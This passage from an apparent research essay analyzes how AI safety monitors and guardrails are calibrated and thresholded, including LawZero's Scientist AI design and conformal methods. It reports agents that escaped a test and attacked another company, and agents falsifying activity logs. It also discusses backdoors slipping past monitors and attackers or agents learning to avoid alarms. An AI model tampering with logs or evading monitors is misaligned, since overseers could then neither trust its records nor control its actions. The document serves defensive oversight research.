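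Contextualization also requires deciding what counts as a direct observation, which is difficult when an agent can tamper with the evidence. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked another company. The agents developed ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. If the log were treated as a direct measurement, the Predictor would learn that an agent had run a command it hadn't, so it is safer to record only that the log shows the command.

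Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. Their rule is to use a communication act in most cases. This guards against treating false claims as facts, but it leaves fewer direct observations from which the Predictor can learn what a factual question means.

### Training without feedback from consequences

The training signal must satisfy consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one that proves most accurate, since its answers may have made the world easier to predict.

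For a monitor, this removes the incentives that arise when its report decides whether an action runs. The Predictor's score doesn't depend on whether the system allows or blocks an action, so it can't gain by blocking or approving everything. Fornasiere and colleagues also count giving one class double weight in a classifier's training as a preference. A developer who worries most about missed harms would therefore leave the training penalties unchanged and lower the reported risk at which the system blocks actions.

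Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop the Predictor from steering the marker. It could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

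Consequence invariance requires the Predictor to treat futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish them. Here, left and right are mirror images, so any pull toward +10 must come with an equal pull toward −10, and the steering strategy fails. But a pull toward 0 is allowed, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyze. The paper requires only the training process to respect the symmetries, because an imperfect Predictor will break some of them by mistake.

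The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the earlier security example, an operator could ask for the risk if the system releases no report (0.90) or if it releases a report of 0.60 (also 0.60).

The Scaffold, the software around the Predictor, normally looks for an answer that stays accurate after people read it, which here is 0.60. If several answers would stay accurate, as in the bank run example, it can choose the least harmful one by an explicit rule that people can inspect. An operator who wants the 0.90 can ask for it directly.

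This approach borrows from the counterfactual oracle but doesn't erase any real warnings. However, the Predictor has to answer questions about situations that may never have occurred, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure those answers are accurate is still an open problem.

### The guardrail

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for two probabilities of a specified harm. One, p₁, is the probability if it releases the answer, and the other, p₀, is the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares their log-odds:

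increase = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)).

It counts a negative result as zero and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause serious harm, so the system gives no prediction.

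The choice of log-odds has a large effect. With α = 0.69, the guardrail withholds an answer if it would roughly double the odds of harm. We calculated three cases:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | withheld |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | released |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | released |

The guardrail blocks an answer that adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and releases one that adds 10 points. Being strict about rare harms makes sense for catastrophes, but an operator who also wants to reduce ordinary harms should add a limit on the increase in probability.

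The same comparison works for actions if there is a safe alternative. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, which might fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Blocking the patch isn't necessarily safe, because it leaves the vulnerability open. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

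Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 10,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.001, far below the threshold. If the increases add, they total 10, which would raise the probability from 0.01% to 69%. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the total risk from the whole deployment.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

A perfect Predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops before that point. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce one:

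1. Harms such as escaping human control take many steps, so the Predictor would have to understate the risk on many related questions.
2. Among all Predictors with about the same training loss, very few make that particular combination of mistakes.
3. Training never rewards a Predictor for causing the harm, so it has no direct reason to favor those few.

The theorem puts the last two steps together. Sort the possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

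probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R by definition, so the average over all bands is too. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how strong the arguments are that C and R are small. If R were 0.001 and C were 1,000, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

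To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals for each, or 10,000 in total. If each wrong approval independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper calls this number illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose that 1% of Predictors have wrongly learned that slow, friendly persuasion is harmless. Each would make most of the 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so the share of dangerous Predictors could be close to 1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges the general problem that its estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful mistakes lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalizes.

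Rare cases are likely to lie in such directions. Suppose the loss is the average squared gap from the posterior, 1% of training questions concern safety, and one in 10,000 of those concerns a certain kind of backdoor. A Predictor that understates the risk by 0.9 on every such backdoor adds less than one millionth to its loss, so it could approve all of them and still have a nearly perfect loss.

R is also hard to measure. A network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as a trained one, so developers can't learn about the low-loss bands that matter by sampling random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

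The third step is more convincing, because removing rewards for real-world results takes away a known source of manipulation, even if nobody can calculate C. But it doesn't remove accidental causes, such as a simple rule that fits the training data and also happens to approve dangerous actions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires only that C be finite and that training never produce kinds of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The wider safety case also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, that training includes enough safety questions, and that the guardrail would be safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

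Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm:

- **Honest mistakes:** A lack of data or computing power may cause errors that don't form a coordinated pattern.
- **Misuse:** People may use an honest Predictor for harmful purposes.
- **Hazards that the data do not reveal:** The theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by what happens in the world.

The last exclusion is especially important for monitors. If a new kind of attack has a true risk of 0.75 but the data support only 0.002, a Predictor that reports 0.002 matches its target. The Predictor will let the attack through but doesn't count as dangerous. Most of the failures measured in guard models and AI judges also look like honest mistakes, so the theorem would not cover them even if C and R were tiny.

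According to a separate argument, the Predictor should rarely report confidence that the posterior doesn't support. For example, on the questions it normally receives, a Predictor with enough computing power should vanishingly rarely report a risk below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the Predictor approaches the posterior on those questions. The result offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

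The paper also doesn't cover deliberately misleading queries, deployments with several interacting Predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of a Predictor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) adds a more basic objection to using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It argues that no outside filter can, in general, catch every harmful input or output, and that if the guardrail is as capable as the system it checks, there is little reason to run the untrusted system.

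### An earlier bound and its critic

Bengio and another group of colleagues had already studied guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025). That paper's guardrail is more cautious because it uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging over theories. Suppose three theories about an action remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm under the theory |
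|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average risk is about 0.03. If "plausible" means a posterior probability of at least 0.05, the cautious guardrail uses theory B's estimate of 0.20. With a risk threshold of 0.10, it blocks an action that a guardrail using the average would allow.

The guarantee holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. If that theory starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its probability has at least a 95% chance of always staying at or above 0.0005. At most 2,000 theories can have that much probability at once. As long as the true theory is among them, the highest risk that any of them gives is at least as high as the true risk. The result holds at every moment and doesn't require the cases to be independent.

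If the true theory isn't on the list, w is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique from August 2026, argues that this makes the reasoning circular. To know that the list contains the true theory, an operator would have to check that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm, and the guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary. The critique also argues that even if the Predictor has no goals, anyone can add software that gives the whole system one, and no theorem about training can prevent this.

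The charge of circularity is too strong as stated. A list of theories can include the true one without anyone knowing which it is, and a list of all possible programs includes every world that a computer could simulate. Bengio and colleagues made this argument for the new design in July, before the critique appeared. But such a long list gives the true theory a tiny starting probability. If that probability, w, is 10⁻¹², the guardrail has to consider theories with probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. For almost any action, at least one of those theories will probably predict harm, so the guardrail would block nearly everything, even though the guarantee would still hold.

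The critique addresses the 2025 bound. The new theorem doesn't need the true theory because it measures harm by the posterior, but the difficulty remains in a separate assumption that the posterior recognizes the relevant dangers. For an operator choosing a monitor, that assumption is most of what a guarantee should establish. As far as we know, LawZero has not replied. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the critique under its rule against text written by language models, so the critique may have had few readers.

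### What LawZero has built

No published experiment yet shows that the design works. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In November, LawZero's research page still listed no test of contextualization or of the Predictor. Its most recent experimental paper was about whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and they plan to test each component at increasing scales.

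*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a final product. LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November that LawZero planned to show its first working products in 2027.

How much of the argument applies to that guardrail will depend on how LawZero builds it. The paper says the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, since such a model has already learned from ordinary text in which people pursue goals. A guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model would be quicker to build and could provide useful evidence about calibration, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start wouldn't apply to it.

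An early test could use much smaller models. Developers could train two on the same records, one with contextualization and one without, then ask both whether an agent's claims about its work were true. Comparing their Brier scores on claims with known answers would show whether contextualization helps. A harder test, closer to a monitor's job, would be to train the models on agents that were usually truthful and test them on agents that often lied.

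### Whether random audits can still correct it

The Scientist AI design doesn't allow the continuous retraining on random audits that Christiano proposes. Results from deployment can't change the current training run, but they can become ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run, so the correction is only delayed.

In Christiano's bound, the possible damage from this delay grows with the number of decisions made before retraining. For the agent in the running example, that number rises from 30,000 to 900,000 if a new Predictor takes three months instead of three days.

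An operator could shorten the delay by adding audit results to the context of later questions, without changing the Predictor's weights. If a reviewer found that a command had deleted backups, the Predictor would take that finding into account when it judged the next such command. This seems compatible with the design, because Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor use new documents as evidence once they have been contextualized.

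With contextualization, the Predictor would also treat a reviewer's verdict as a communication act, so it would learn that the reviewer called an action safe, not that the action was safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a backdoor, and reviewers find only a tenth of backdoors but never raise a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a backdoor is still 47%. A monitor trained to match the verdicts would learn to report a much lower risk. But when the Predictor disagrees with reviewers, an operator can't easily tell which of them is wrong.

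The framework can represent selective labels too. It models both the facts and which of them people observed, so the Predictor could in principle account for a dataset that contains only flagged actions. To do this well, it would need to know why people observed some cases and not others. Drawing cases at random with a known probability provides that information, so the records should include how staff chose each case.

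Using audits to choose between Predictors is harder to reconcile with the design. If an operator runs two versions and keeps the one with the better audit score, deployment results influence the selection, which consequence invariance forbids. The risk depends on how the audit labels each action. If the label is based on harm that occurred after people read the reports, the score can favor a version that steered people toward predictable outcomes. If reviewers instead judge each action without seeing the report or the decision, the report can't affect the label, so a version can't raise its score by steering the case. Earlier reports might still affect which actions arrive later, so the operator should test both versions on the same actions.

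An exception for such blind audits would preserve most of the rule's purpose. Bengio and colleagues say they may eventually want to relax their formal requirement, which is hard to check from a system's behavior, but they don't work out an exception like this.

A more modest option is to leave the Predictor alone and correct its reports in the Scaffold. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so people can inspect the whole correction, and it has almost no room for a hidden goal. Within days, it could fix a general tendency to understate risk, but it couldn't separate a backdoor from a harmless change if the Predictor gave both the same report.

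## From confidence to action: when stepping in is worth it

An operator needs a rule for acting on a monitor's report, however the report was produced and whether or not it has been corrected. In the running example, the operator has so far blocked every action with a report above 0.5. That threshold makes sense only if blocking a harmless action is as bad as allowing a harmful one.

### A threshold from costs

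Suppose that stopping a harmless action costs 1 unit, perhaps a few minutes of someone's time, and missing a harmful one costs 50. If an action has probability p of being harmful, stopping it costs 1 − p on average and letting it run costs 50p. The operator should therefore stop it when 50p > 1 − p, or

p > 1/51, about 0.02.

The 0.05 group is above this threshold, so the operator should stop those actions too. One day's costs for the graded monitor are:

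| Actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Reports above 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 2,020 |
| Reports above 0.02 | 19 | 419 | 1,369 |
| All | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

This calculation depends on the monitor being calibrated. If the monitor outputs 0.01 for the 0.05 group, the system lets those 420 actions run. The operator loses 1,050 units to the 21 harmful ones and saves 399 on the harmless ones, a net loss of 651 units a day. If the monitor outputs 0.20 for the same group, the error adds no loss, because the system would stop those actions at 0.05 too.

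ECE ranks these two errors in the wrong order. The harmful one raises ECE by 0.0017 and the harmless one by 0.0063. An operator who knows the threshold should therefore check calibration mainly near that threshold.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, trained a second model to withhold a report when its probability is likely to be wrong. The method doesn't withhold predictions just because they are uncertain, since a doctor can use a well-founded estimate of a 30% risk of cancer. It reduced calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with simpler ways of choosing which reports to withhold, though it may not detect unreliable reports on new kinds of data. A monitor could use the same approach to send cases to staff when its probability is likely to be wrong.

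### Interventions that fail or do damage

The threshold of 1/51 assumes that stepping in always prevents the harm. This is reasonable when the system blocks a command, but operators also use milder interventions, such as warning the agent or undoing its last step.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare an agent's results with and without a critic, a model that predicts failure and interrupts the agent. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Let r be the share of those that the critic rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so the critic helps only if

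p > d ÷ (r + d).

The same reasoning applies to a single action. If allowing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one, the threshold for stepping in is d ÷ (50r + d), where r is the share of harmful actions the intervention stops and d is the share of harmless actions it interrupts. The threshold is 1/51 when r and d are both 1. If a warning stops only a fifth of harmful actions but interrupts every harmless one, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 0.09, so a warning is no longer justified for the 0.05 group.

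The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Temperature scaling made little difference. With the undo method, success was 38.0% before scaling and 38.5% after it. The success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7, fell by at most four percentage points.

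The critic did help a Qwen agent that failed 89% of simulated household tasks in a pilot. In this case, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before deploying a critic. This is a sensible check, but its estimate of d can be rough when few tasks succeed without help, as in the household pilot, where only about five in 50 did.

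An alarm can also look useful by luck, because an agent that retries may succeed whether or not the alarm was right. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and allowing the same number of attempts for each action when comparing them.

### Equal risk, different value

Averages such as r and d hide differences between cases. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the value of an intervention at a particular point in a task as the expected payoff if the system intervenes there. Its advantage is

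expected payoff of intervening − expected payoff of continuing.

A failure probability describes only the second term. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and that handing the task to a stronger model costs 0.05. Two cases can have the same 82% risk of failure but need different decisions:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the stronger model succeeds | 90% | 20% |
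| Payoff of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Payoff of handing off | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Payoff of quitting | 0 | 0 |
| Best decision | hand off | quit |

No threshold on the risk can get both cases right.

Ordinary logs can't show how often this happens because, as with blocked actions, they don't include the outcomes of the options not taken. Zhang and colleagues obtained these outcomes by replaying agents to the same point in a task and running every option from there. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with two small open models as agents and the simulation's built-in planner as the intervention. They measured regret, the average payoff lost compared with the best option.

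A failure score with an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of only 0.06 led to a regret of 0.506. The researchers then kept the input features, the type of predictor and the two-threshold decision rule the same, and changed only what the predictor learned to predict:

| Prediction target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 |
| Payoff of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of intervening | 0.152 |
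| Success of the intervention | 0.124 |
| Payoff of intervening | 0.094 |

The advantage alone did somewhat worse than the payoff of intervening, probably because it doesn't show when quitting is best. The advantage can be positive just because handing off loses less than continuing.

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agents' stated confidence with Platt scaling, which cut expected calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale.

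This is consistent with the loss of 651 units in the running example. There, the operator calculated a fixed threshold from the costs, so a wrong probability put a whole group on the wrong side of it. Zhang and colleagues instead used labeled cases to choose new thresholds after each correction, and that search depends only on the order of the reports. Calibration lets an operator calculate the threshold without searching, but it can't separate cases that share a score.

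Risk alone is enough to decide whether to step in when the intervention always works. In one of their calculations, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and a perfect correction subtracts 0.10. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p on average and stepping in is worth 0.9, so the system should step in whenever p > 1/15. Blocking a dangerous command often comes close to always working, so a calibrated probability of harm may be nearly all the information needed to decide whether to block. That probability is much less useful for predicting whether a warning, a retry or a handoff will help.

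Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff:

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Act on failure risk | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Act on predicted intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

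The fourth policy succeeded more often than the third with fewer handoffs, in a setting where its decisions affected what happened next. But its average payoff was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting immediately. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

The benefit depends on having a useful intervention. On mathematics problems, where the agent's own model rechecked the answer, regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. On research questions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

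Replaying tasks roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data, though in a separate test a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the gain. Developers could also replay coding agents' tasks in a sandbox, but they can't replay an email that an agent has already sent to a customer. The experiments measured failed tasks, so the results may not hold for harmful actions.

### Setting the threshold from labeled cases

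An operator who doesn't trust the stated probabilities can use conformal methods, which set a threshold from labeled cases so that the error rate stays under a target. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use them to limit either false alarms or missed detections. To miss at most 5% of harmful actions, an operator could:

1. Collect a random sample of 99 harmful actions and the monitor's report on each.
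2. Sort the reports from lowest to highest.
3. Stop every future action with a report at least as high as the fifth lowest.

In general, if the sample contains n harmful actions, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

(misses in the sample + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target.

Here, four misses give 5/100. The method works because a new harmful action of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the lowest five.

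The reports don't have to be accurate probabilities, since only their order matters. If the monitor stated 0.01 for the 0.05 group, the method would produce a lower threshold. But the sample has to include harmful actions that the monitor blocked, or the only harmful actions in it will be ones the monitor rated as safe.

The 5% is an average over possible samples. With 99 cases, the true miss rate will typically differ from it by about two percentage points. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the chance that an unlucky sample pushes the miss rate above the target, but it raises more false alarms. Low targets also require enough data. With fewer than 19 harmful cases, an operator can guarantee a 5% miss rate only by stopping everything.

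A guarantee also can't make an uninformative monitor useful. In the running example, 19% of harmful actions get the lowest report, as do nearly all the harmless ones. To miss at most 5% of harmful actions, the system would have to stop every action, at a cost of 9,900 units instead of 1,369. The target miss rate should therefore be based on the costs as well.

Schirmer and colleagues saw the same dependence. With a verifier trained for the task, their method caught nearly all unsafe replies while keeping false alarms under the target, but with Llama Guard on a different set of conversations, it caught fewer than 80%. Coarse reports cause a related problem. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with the Brier-score reward RLCR used so few confidence levels that its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed.

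### Intervals for AI judges

For judges that give ratings, the same approach produces an interval. Suppose an operator has 99 texts that both people and the judge have rated. If the 90th smallest gap between the two ratings is 0.8, the operator can turn a new rating of 4 from the judge into an interval from 3.2 to 4.8. This interval should contain the human rating 90% of the time.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions of this method with three judges. On summaries, most versions came close to the target of 90% coverage. Coverage was often lower on reasoning tasks, possibly because each set had only about 200 examples. Some intervals were too wide to be much use. When GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, one of the best versions produced intervals that averaged 2.6 points wide. An operator can still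 use wide intervals to decide which ratings to send to a person.

*CS-WCP* (2026) cautions that coverage doesn't show that a judge is accurate, unbiased or fit to make decisions alone, and recommends treating a large set of possible verdicts as an abstention.

### When new cases differ from the labeled ones

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the labeled cases together with the new ones, nothing would show which were which. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists common ways this assumption fails when AI judges compare models, including harder prompts, new families of models and gradual change over time. Even identical prompts don't guarantee exchangeability. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a changed model may write in a different style, which can alter what a given score from the judge means. An operator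 who upgrades an agent may therefore need a new threshold for its monitor.

The loss of coverage can be severe. When Sheng and colleagues set their intervals using news summaries and applied them to dialogue summaries, the intervals for factual consistency contained the human rating only 18 to 24% of the time, against a target of 90%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for agents' tool calls, with a 2% limit on errors. One method's fixed thresholds stayed within the limit on sets of tools it had never seen. But when attacks no longer used verbatim text, the error rate with a fixed threshold averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought the errors back under the limit.

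Attackers can raise the monitor's miss rate by choosing which commands to use. If an attacker learns which harmful commands get a report of 0.002 and uses only those, the monitor misses all of them, rather than the 19% implied by the labeled sample. An agent that learns to avoid the monitor's alarms would have the same effect.

An average can also hide such a failure. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered questions alone, then showed them other AI agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In a combined system of four models, overall coverage was still 76%, but it fell from 87% to 47% on a group of questions where the system had been less confident. The questions hadn't changed, so a check for unusual inputs would have missed the failure.

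*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes fully removing the exchangeability assumption as an open problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids the assumption by adjusting the system's caution after each observed loss, but this needs regular feedback on outcomes and isn't well suited to rare catastrophes.

Fresh random audits can make the labeled cases match new ones again, but this is slow. In the running example, 200 random reviews a day would find about two harmful actions, so collecting 99 would take about 50 days. A threshold set this way could keep up with gradual changes in an agent's work, but not with an attacker who changes methods every week.
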